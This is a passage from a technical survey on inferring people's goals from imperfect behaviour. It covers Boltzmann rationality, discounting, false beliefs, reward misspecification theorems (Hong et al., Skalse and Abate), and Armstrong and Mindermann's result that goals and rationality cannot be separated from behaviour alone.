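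The reason is that a rational person may do the same thing under several different goals. Suppose the robot knows the kiln is worth 10 to the woman and wants to find out whether the bench is worth 6 or 2. If she is perfectly rational, she goes to the kiln in both cases and the robot learns nothing. If she discounts by 0.8 per step and otherwise chooses without error, the kiln feels worth 3.28 to her. A bench worth 6 then feels worth 4.8, so she goes to it, while a bench worth 2 feels worth 1.6, so she goes to the kiln, and the robot can tell the two cases apart from a single visit.

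A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver wanted to merge into the right lane. The simulation used four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven time steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so an observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when they cared a great deal about speed, and the observer gained 0.70 units from watching them. A second inference method, which produces a single best estimate, also recovered the reward weights more accurately from the shortsighted drivers. But Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true weights, which made its task easier than a real observer's.

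They also proved that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, one action gives an unknown positive reward and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the rewarded action, whatever the size of the reward. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often as the reward grows, so an observer can infer its size from the frequency. With β = 0.5, for example, she takes it 62 percent of the time if the reward is 1 and 73 percent of the time if it is 2. The proof assumes that the observer knows both the person's exact choice probabilities and her β, because the probabilities alone determine only β times the reward.

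Chan and colleagues also compared rationality with each bias at its best strength, which they picked from the same results. They therefore showed that some degree of bias helps, but people's actual biases may be stronger or weaker than that. In the original workshop example, the bias hurts, because even with a perfect model of the woman, the robot gets about a tenth as much evidence per day from her as it would from a woman with the same goal and β who did not discount. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot, but this wouldn't help with bystanders, who aren't giving demonstrations.

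### Temptation and false beliefs

A constant discount per step makes the woman impatient in a consistent way, but people also make plans and then abandon them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × d, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

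How a person handles a change in her priorities depends on whether she predicts it. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* if she expects her future self to share her present priorities, and *sophisticated* if she predicts the change. In their example, a naive walker sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in when she gets close. A sophisticated walker with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A standard model has trouble explaining the naive walker's path. If she wanted a donut, another branch of the same chain was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

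Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs, type of discounting and noise level together. They gave it data on three outings by the same walker, who ended up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she took the long way around on the outing that ended there.

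Of 50 people asked the same question, 54 percent chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this does not show that most people would make that choice. Other experiments support the idea better. The 120 people who rated explanations for single outings knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation highest for the naive path and avoidance of temptation highest for the detour.

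Evans and colleagues also considered false beliefs. When participants no longer knew whether the walker was well informed, they explained the same paths more often by her false beliefs or her preferences than by temptation. She might not have known about the closer branch, or she might have headed for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. In the workshop, a false belief can produce the bench visits without any discounting. If the woman thinks the kiln has less than a 60 percent chance of being free, and a wasted walk is worth nothing to her, the bench looks better even though the kiln is worth 10.

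A person can also know where everything is and be wrong about what her actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people whose behavior makes sense given their own beliefs about how the world works. In one simulation, a person moved around a grid with scrambled controls, so pressing "left" might take her down. She did not know this and chose sensibly given what she thought the buttons did. A standard method that assumed she understood the controls failed to learn the correct rewards. Reddy and colleagues could recover the rewards accurately by first estimating her beliefs about the controls and then using them in the inference.

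The researchers estimated those beliefs by watching her perform tasks whose goals they already knew. Several tasks were better than one, because a single task is consistent with too many possible beliefs. If a person is trying to reach a particular square, any action makes sense if she thinks every button leads there. A variant of an earlier method, which tried to learn her beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' method.

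Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. Using their method, the researchers inferred that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. They then used this to infer what each player was trying to do and carry it out under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

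This is some of the better evidence that real people have systematic false beliefs that a machine can estimate and use. However, it concerns only where a player wanted the craft to go next, and the experiments on recovering a whole reward function used simulated people. Like calibrating β, the method also needs tasks with known goals.

More recent papers add other causes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some apparently irrational behavior to imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from her actions. It assumes that both she and the observer know how the environment works. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings because their attention is limited.

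### Plans that go wrong

Some mistakes leave a person unable to reach her goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who locks herself out of her house because she didn't think about her keys. Noise in individual actions explains this poorly, since each step of leaving the house was deliberate.

The model allows for mistakes at three levels. A person may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word she is trying to spell. She may plan only a few steps ahead, act on that partial plan and then plan again, with the number of steps varying at random each time. She may also take an action she did not intend.

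In one experiment, a character in a maze wanted one of three gems, some of which were behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one sequence, the character wanted the red gem and used a key on the first door in its way without collecting the two other keys within reach. It then came to a second door and was stuck.

People who watched this recognized the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the character would never get it. A Boltzmann observer instead lowered its probability for the red gem and raised its probability for the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The model assumes that the character planned the whole route, and a character that had planned a route to the red gem would not have wasted the key.

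That error is especially bad for an agent trying to protect people's options. Someone who has mistakenly made her goal harder to reach may need help keeping what remains of it, but the Boltzmann observer takes her mistake as evidence that she never wanted it.

Across 16 such sequences, Alanqary and colleagues' model correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people. It did better than the Boltzmann model overall, and far better on the sequences with bad planning. On the sequences where the character only made slips, the simpler noise models did slightly better. A second experiment, with 27 people, used lettered blocks. When a character trying to spell "pear" stacked the letters as "paer", people identified the intended word before the character corrected the mistake.

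The characters in these experiments followed scripts, so their goals were known and the viewers' guesses could be right or wrong. The correlation of 0.87, however, measures how closely the model's guesses match the viewers' guesses. It shows that the model captures how people interpret mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often real people make the mistakes the model describes.

### What language models assume about people

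Systems such as AutoToM leave the rationality model implicit in a language model's judgments, so their inferences depend on that model's assumptions about people. Those assumptions might be realistic, since the model's training text includes a great deal about bias and temptation.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles from a large set of human data. Each model predicted what a person would choose, and the predictions were compared with the choices that maximize *expected value*, the average payoff of a gamble. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximize expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with them. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's actual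 choices was 0.61.

Stronger models generally predicted more rational behavior, and so did models that reasoned before answering. When the models answered immediately, their predictions were less rational but usually no closer to human behavior. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers, for example, sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to the human choices than its predictions about humans were.

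A person may reasonably prefer a safe payoff to a gamble with a higher expected value, so a choice that departs from expected value is not necessarily a mistake. A system that predicts behavior still has to account for such departures, whatever their cause.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, which is closer to the robot's. They gave the models pairs of choices, such as one person taking a single candy over two others, and asked them to judge which choice showed a stronger liking for a particular candy. These judgments produced a ranking of 47 choices. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking was almost the same as that of a Bayesian observer that uses the standard Boltzmann formula with β = 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was lower, at 0.68, when the choices were between electric shocks instead of candies.

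GPT-4o's ranking of the candy choices agreed even more closely with people's rankings, at 0.97. People tend to interpret others' choices as rational even though their own often are not. Human reviewers may therefore find the model's inferences sensible only because they too assume that people choose rationally.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on donuts and gems, in which people readily allowed for mistakes. The difference is probably that observers in those experiments could see a detour or a wasted key, which showed that something had gone wrong. The candy choices were single decisions with no history, and nothing in them suggested an error. The ten days in the workshop are more like the candy choices if the robot records only where the woman ends up, and more like the walks past the donut shop if it records her route.

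Evidence on newer models is less direct. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports on a study in which language models played a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all choose 0. Real players choose higher numbers, so a good player has to predict how far the others will reason. The models often guessed too low and lost, whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. According to The Daily Star, the researchers recreated the conditions of 16 earlier experiments and tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

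A low guess is weaker evidence of what a model expects of others than a direct prediction is, because the guess also depends on how the model plays. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested in the same game chose lower numbers than people did, with Llama as the exception, but adjusted to rule changes much as people do. They also failed to find the best strategy in a two-player version, where the lower number always wins, so no prediction about the opponent is needed. Guessing low therefore does not mean that the models reason perfectly.

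*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering make more rational choices than models that don't, across several model families and sizes. That fits the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results, but a model's own choices may differ from the choices it predicts people will make. A designer who wants to use a current language model to infer bystanders' goals would have to test it on that task, using people whose goals are known by some other means.

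## How large the error in the inferred goals can be

In the workshop, a robot that assumes a discount of 0.7 for a woman whose discount is 0.8 still favors her true goal after ten days, while a robot that assumes no discount practically rules it out. Designers would like to know whether, in general, a slightly wrong rationality model causes only a slight error in the inferred goals.

Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about this, and their conclusions look opposed.

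### A tiny error that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies an observer that picks the single reward function under which the observed behavior is most probable, instead of computing a posterior. Each reward function is described by one or more parameters, written θ. The paper measures the error in the inferred goals as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and the error in the rationality model as the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

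Their first theorem covers any setting in which actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose policy stays within that limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goals is more than half the largest value possible.

The proof constructs this person backward from the data, starting with the assumed policy and a reward function far from the one the observer will infer. It raises the probability of actions in a very narrow window around each observed action, but only under that distant reward function. The windows contain so little probability in total that the divergence stays tiny. But the observed actions are now the most likely ones under the distant reward function, so an observer with the right model would infer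 it. An observer with the assumed model, which doesn't include the windows, infers a different one.

In an example from the paper, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are worth more to her if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann formula, except that when θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 1. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is actually near 0.

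Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The person's quirk has to match exactly the actions the observer saw, while almost identical actions remain unlikely. Even this person would rarely produce the data, because the windows are so narrow. The construction also needs continuous actions. If the person can only choose between a bench and a kiln, any large change in the probability of either one shows up in the divergence.

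### An error that stays in proportion

The second theorem gives a guarantee:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average of D(real policy ‖ assumed policy)

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations she gets into while pursuing her true goal. Halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred goals.

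The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downward everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak and can't level off. To give the intuition, Hong and colleagues point out that someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. The condition fails in another of their examples, where a walker is in the middle of a small grid. Going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so an observer who sees her go up can't tell whether θ is low or high.

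With plenty of data, the inferred θ is the one that best fits the behavior under the assumed model. The true θ fits less well, but its average log-likelihood is lower by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a θ at distance d from the inferred one has an average log-likelihood lower by at least c × d² ÷ 2. This gives the guarantee that, for the true θ, d² is at most 2 ÷ c times the divergence.

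In the workshop, let θ be how much more the woman values the kiln than the bench, from −4 (the bench goal) to 4 (the kiln goal). With β = 0.5, 2 ÷ c is about 76. The table shows what happens when her true θ is 4 and she discounts by some amount per step, but the robot's model leaves out the discount.

| Her discount per step | Days at the kiln | Divergence | Limit on the squared error | Robot's estimate of θ | Actual squared error |
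|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 83% | 0.011 | 0.87 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.32 | 24 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 0.86 | 66 | −1.5 | 31 |

For the mildest discount, the guaranteed limit on the error is useful because it is close to the actual error. For the strongest discount, the limit is above 64, the largest squared error possible on this scale, so it rules nothing out. With that discount, the robot concludes that she prefers the bench.

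Hong and colleagues also proved that the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias, both for a wrong discount factor and for false beliefs about the effects of actions. These limits can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the limit on the divergence is 500 for a person whose real factor is 0.97.

### Tests in grid worlds and a landing game

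Errors in experiments were much smaller than these limits allow. Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. She could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and she had to avoid lava. Her moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, and it considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4. The researchers then gave her one of two biases and gradually strengthened it. She either underestimated how often moves go astray or discounted future rewards too steeply. In these experiments, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences always went with small errors.

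They found the same pattern in the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations at a time. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

To test this with real behavior, the researchers recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed near-optimal play with this imitation policy, and the error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation policy's share grew.

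These results are encouraging, but every experiment had only one unknown number. In the human test, the model also improved by blending in the right answer, so every step brought it closer to the truth. Designers who add one bias to a model but overlook another may not improve it as steadily.

### A stricter standard for the inferred goals

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which mistakes an observer's rationality model can contain if the observer must still be certain to infer the right goals. They assumed that the observer has watched someone for long enough to know her policy exactly. They used two standards for "right". Under the weaker one, the inferred and true reward functions must have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, the two functions must rank all policies in the same order.

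Neither standard distinguishes a small error from a large one, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces them with a distance between reward functions. An assumed model is ε-robust to a person's real one if every reward function that explains her behavior under the assumed model lies within ε of her true reward function. The definition also requires that the same bound holds when the assumed model is correct, that she never does anything the assumed model makes impossible, and that the two models differ.

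Their distance, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is designed to be small only when it is safe to act on one reward function in place of the other. Some changes to a reward function, such as adding the same amount to every outcome, do not change how it ranks policies. STARC removes them by replacing each reward function with its smallest equivalent version, then rescales both to length 1 and takes half the ordinary distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For two reward functions at right angles, the formula gives about 0.71, although the paper puts this case near 0.5.

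Skalse and Abate proved that STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance means that some choice of policies makes the regret large.

### What each rationality model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if all policies must be ranked correctly | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right |
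|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any behavior in which every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | A wrong weight on randomness, and others that are hard to describe simply |

An observer that assumes perfect optimality treats every action it sees as optimal. If the woman sometimes uses the bench and sometimes the kiln, it concludes that she values them equally. It therefore infers a false goal from any departure from perfect choice. Even when she chooses perfectly, her actions fit many reward functions that share her best policy but rank the other policies differently.

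In the Boltzmann-rational model, using the wrong positive value of β only rescales the inferred rewards and does not change the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification. An Alignment Forum summary of the 2023 paper, also titled *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. The same condition explains why the robot can infer the kiln goal for a woman who discounts by 0.9 per step, who uses the kiln on most days, but not for one who discounts by 0.8, who doesn't.

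The Boltzmann formula is probably not the only model that tolerates a wrong β. Skalse and Abate showed that if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward make only small changes in behavior, its predictions must depend at least partly on the size of the rewards. Otherwise it would have to predict the same behavior for every goal, since any reward function can be scaled down toward zero. A model whose predictions depend on reward size will usually tolerate some error in that size.

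### Opposite goals behind nearly identical behavior

Nearly correct predictions do not guarantee that the inferred goals are nearly correct. Skalse and Abate proved that a model provides this guarantee only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition when the distance between reward functions is measured by STARC, and the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous.

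This happens because people who hardly care can want opposite things and still act almost alike. With β = 0.5, the woman goes to the kiln on 51 percent of days if θ is 0.1 and on 49 percent if θ is −0.1. STARC puts these two goals at the maximum distance of 1, but an error of about two and a half percentage points in the model is enough to confuse one goal with the other. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't help, because the kiln could be worth 10 and the bench 9.9, or the other way around.

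This is a smaller problem than it seems for an agent that protects options. STARC measures loss relative to what the person has at stake, so a reversed preference counts as the largest possible error even when she loses only 0.1 from it. The robot compares her loss with a penalty of 0.5, so it could tolerate that mistake. Setting a minimum size for the differences that affect her choices, instead of for the raw rewards, would exclude these pairs.

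### Potential shaping and the discount rate

A wrong discount rate causes a more serious problem, which comes from a way of changing a reward function known as *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. On every step, the person gains the discounted potential of the state she enters and loses the potential of the one she leaves. If she discounts by γ, and only then, these gains and losses cancel in every comparison between actions, so she behaves exactly the same under R₁ and R₂.

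Suppose that at the door the woman chooses between the bench and a corridor that leads to the kiln. The door and the corridor are the only states from which she moves. She discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, and the kiln's reward comes one step after the corridor's. Goal B in the table is goal A shaped with a potential of 100 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
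|---|---|---|
| Using the bench | 6 | 6 |
| Entering the corridor | 0 | 80 |
| Using the kiln | 10 | −90 |
| Value of the kiln route at 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value of the kiln route at 0.9 | 9 | −1 |

The kiln route is worth 8 under both goals at her own discount, so she behaves the same way under either, and a robot will draw the same inference from her behavior. If the robot assumes a discount of 0.9, the kiln route is better than the bench under goal A but worse under goal B, so no single inference can be close to both goals. A smaller mismatch between the discounts can have the same effect if the potential is larger. For example, a potential of 1,000 would reverse the comparison if the robot assumed a discount of 0.81.

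Skalse and Abate proved that this happens wherever actions affect what happens next. If the assumed discount differs at all from the real one, the inferred reward function isn't guaranteed to be within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one. The theorem covers every model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including all three in the table of tolerances. This matters because estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely. The typical error may be smaller, but the observer can't rule out one this large from the behavior and the model alone.

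An error about the *dynamics* (what each action leads to) has the same effect. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor goes straight, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. A walker on that floor behaves the same under both, but an observer who thinks the floor is firm would expect her to step right under the first and avoid that step under the second. A bystander's false beliefs create the same mismatch, because she plans with different dynamics from those the observer assumes.

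The observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which this kind of error was sometimes catastrophic. The robot in the workshop would make this error if it assumed the kiln was free on all seven days when the woman used the bench, but the kiln was already taken on some of them.

### Using the inferred goals in a changed world

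Pairs like goals A and B can cause large errors even when the rationality model is correct. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate considered an observer that learns a reward function under one set of dynamics and then uses it under another. Even if the dynamics change only slightly, the learned function can be at the maximum STARC distance of 1 from the true one. The same is true of a change in the discount factor.

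According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any reward function that explains the behavior under the paper's maximum-entropy model gives the right difference in value between two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. The exact reward function is needed only for questions such as what would happen under different dynamics. The robot has to answer such a question, because a crate in front of the kiln changes where the woman's actions lead.

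Economists deal with the ambiguity with a *normalization*, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. This picks one reward function from each family of functions related by shaping. Every member of the family fits the behavior equally well, so the analyst has to justify the normalization from knowledge of the subject.

Without a restriction of this sort, planning for the worst case gives an observer no reason to prefer one policy to another. In an example from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), an observer watches someone who always chooses optimally in one environment and has to pick a policy for her in another. If there is no limit on how large the rewards can be, then for every policy the observer might pick, some reward function that fits the observed behavior makes the error as large as one likes.

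### Why the two sets of theorems differ

The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of error. The squared distance that Hong and colleagues use is 0.04 between a θ of 0.1 and a θ of −0.1, which are opposite preferences. It is 9,801 between a θ of 1 and a θ of 100, which rank the bench and the kiln alike. STARC gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The robot with the crate needs to know both which place the woman prefers, for which STARC is the relevant measure, and how much she would lose, which depends on θ itself.

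The two groups also disagree about whether exactly one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues assume so and set ambiguity aside. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that the earlier paper leaves mostly unexamined.

Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the probability of any action. If θ is free to vary in that direction, the log-probability has zero curvature there, so no positive c satisfies strong log-concavity. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore excludes the pairs of reward functions that produce the negative results on discounting and dynamics. Hong and colleagues' experiments exclude them too, since changing the value of one goal or the position of one landing pad can't amount to potential shaping.

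The last difference is that Skalse and Abate consider the worst case, while Hong and colleagues consider an average. Skalse and Abate require the inference to be good for every reward function under consideration, so a single bad pair breaks the guarantee. Hong and colleagues' positive result concerns one true reward function and averages over the data the person is likely to produce. Neither paper estimates how often real people's goals and biases combine to produce a bad inference.

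### What a short list of goals rescues

Goal B is strange because it describes a woman who loves entering a corridor and hates using the kiln at the end of it. Designers could leave such goals off the robot's list, which helps considerably. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results on discounting and dynamics may not hold once the set of possible reward functions is small enough to contain no bad pairs. For example, if the person gets a reward from only one kind of step, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, so assuming the wrong one doesn't matter for the best policy.

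The original workshop example is less extreme. The robot considers only the kiln goal and the bench goal, and the woman, who has the kiln goal, discounts by 0.8. With enough data, the robot settles on the right goal for any assumed discount between about 0.26 and 0.91. If the robot considered the full set of reward functions, any error in the assumed discount would remove this guarantee.

According to Skalse and Abate, a model restricted to a short list of goals tolerates an error only if the error looks, on that list, like one the model tolerated before the restriction, or if the restriction has removed the bad pairs. If designers are 95 percent sure that a bystander's goal is on the list, they can be at most 95 percent sure of a guarantee that depends on it. If her goal is missing, the robot will still settle on whichever listed goal fits her behavior best.

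Designers know less about what a bystander is likely to want than about what a user is likely to want, so a short list of candidate goals is hardest to justify for bystanders. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids choosing a rationality model by hand. It trains a system on examples of behavior paired with the reward functions behind them, which again requires people whose goals are already known.

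A good fit to the data doesn't show that designers have chosen the right rationality model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that a maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and that with a normalization the explanation is unique. If a person chooses by some other rule, the model still returns a single reward function that accounts for everything she does, but that function may not be hers.

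## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from rationality

So far the robot has combined its list of goals with one rationality model at a time. Suppose it now has to infer both the bystander's goal and the rationality model from what it sees.

The woman might have the kiln goal, discount by 0.8 per step and have a β of 0.5, in which case she uses the bench on 68 percent of days. Or she might have the bench goal, not discount at all and choose more carelessly, with a β of 0.19. Her action values then differ by 4, so the odds that she uses the bench are exp(0.76) to 1, which is again a probability of 68 percent. Both descriptions give every possible record the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged however long the robot watches. Her goal is *unidentifiable* from this kind of data, meaning that no amount of it can determine her goal.

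Changing the room would help distinguish impatience from carelessness. If someone moved the kiln to one step from the door, the impatient woman would use the bench on only 17 percent of days, while the careless one would still use it on 68 percent. A week or two of observations in the new layout would usually be enough to tell which she is.

But the test works because the robot is considering only two descriptions. Suppose a kiln within easy reach tempts people, as the donut shop tempted the walker in the experiments by Evans and colleagues. If the temptation adds about 12.4 to the kiln's appeal from one step away and nothing from five steps away, a careless woman with the bench goal would also use the bench on 68 percent of days in the old layout and 17 percent in the new one. Another test might rule this out, but someone could then find another combination of goal and rationality model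 that passes every test so far.

### Every goal fits some rationality model

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is a general problem. Their argument has four steps.

1. The observer knows the person's whole policy, which covers what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Watching her for longer would add nothing.
2. Her planner, their term for the rationality model, can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy.
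3. For every reward function, there is then a planner that turns it into her policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns what she actually does. Her behavior therefore rules out no reward function at all.
4. An agent that acts on her behalf still has to do something. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

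To see where the half comes from, suppose the robot must block one of two places and knows only that one is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1. If it always blocks the same place, it may take away the good one every time. If it tosses a coin, it takes away the good one half the time, and no other rule has a better worst case.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem with two that Amin and Singh described in 2016. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behavior is best. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this harmless, although the robot with the crate needs to know the scale. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when the observer has seen the person in too few environments, and it disappears if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person under every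 possible set of dynamics. More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity between goals and rationality, because the argument for it starts from full knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

They also connect the result to David Hume's claim that facts alone never imply what ought to be. Here the facts are the woman's actions, and the "ought" is the standard by which some of them count as mistakes.

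### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The second step is easy to object to, since nobody believes that people's planners are arbitrary functions. But Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the problem isn't solved by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, which researchers rely on in most of science.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation is a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function. Three pairs reproduce any policy without telling us anything sensible about the person:

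| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome has a reward of 0 | She follows a fixed script, whatever her rewards are |
| To do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything else, with a reward of −1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

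A robot that accepted the first pair would have no reason to protect any of her options. The second pair implies that she never makes a mistake, and the third implies that she makes one at every step.

The three pairs in the table are nearly as simple as any pair that fits her policy can be. A program for any fitting pair needs only one short extra instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) to produce her policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair. Adding a few lines to a program for her policy produces any of the three pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length.

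Another pair reverses the true explanation. If the woman has the kiln goal, we can negate every reward and give her a planner that seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. In the Boltzmann formula, this planner has β = −0.5 instead of 0.5. The two minus signs cancel, so the predictions are identical, and the program's length changes only slightly.

How much this matters depends on what "slightly" means. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs took ten bits, the reversed explanation would start out about 1,000 times less probable than the true one. The prior could then strongly favor the right sign, but only because of the choice of programming language. In a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest score, the reversed explanation might be shorter, and observing more behavior could not correct the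 error.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also depends on the choice of language, and they acknowledge that it is false in some languages. For example, someone who already knew the true planner and reward function could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for both. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as searching for a maximum or reversing a sign take little code. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old open question.

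They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the three pairs. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone or of the planner alone doesn't exclude them either, because each pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but using one pair in some situations and another in the rest could get around this rule.

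To conclude that simplicity favors the wrong explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the right one to be more complex than these pairs. They call this a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. A correct account would have to include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. These are good reasons to doubt that the right explanation is among the simplest.

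### How people understand each other

People guess each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still applies to people, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behavior.

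Agreement between people does not show that their shared assumptions are true. Liu and colleagues found that people interpret others' choices much as if those choices followed the Boltzmann formula, even though their own choices often depart from it. Still, the reply shows that the theorem rules out only inferring goals without assumptions, and leaves open how modest those assumptions can be.

The robot could also ask the woman what she wants. This doesn't refute the theorem, because her policy includes everything she would say in answer to any question, and for any goal there is a planner under which she would misreport it. Her answers help only if the robot assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. That is also a normative assumption, fairly safe for a question about a kiln but less safe for questions about her own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's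 reports about their own values vary with question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

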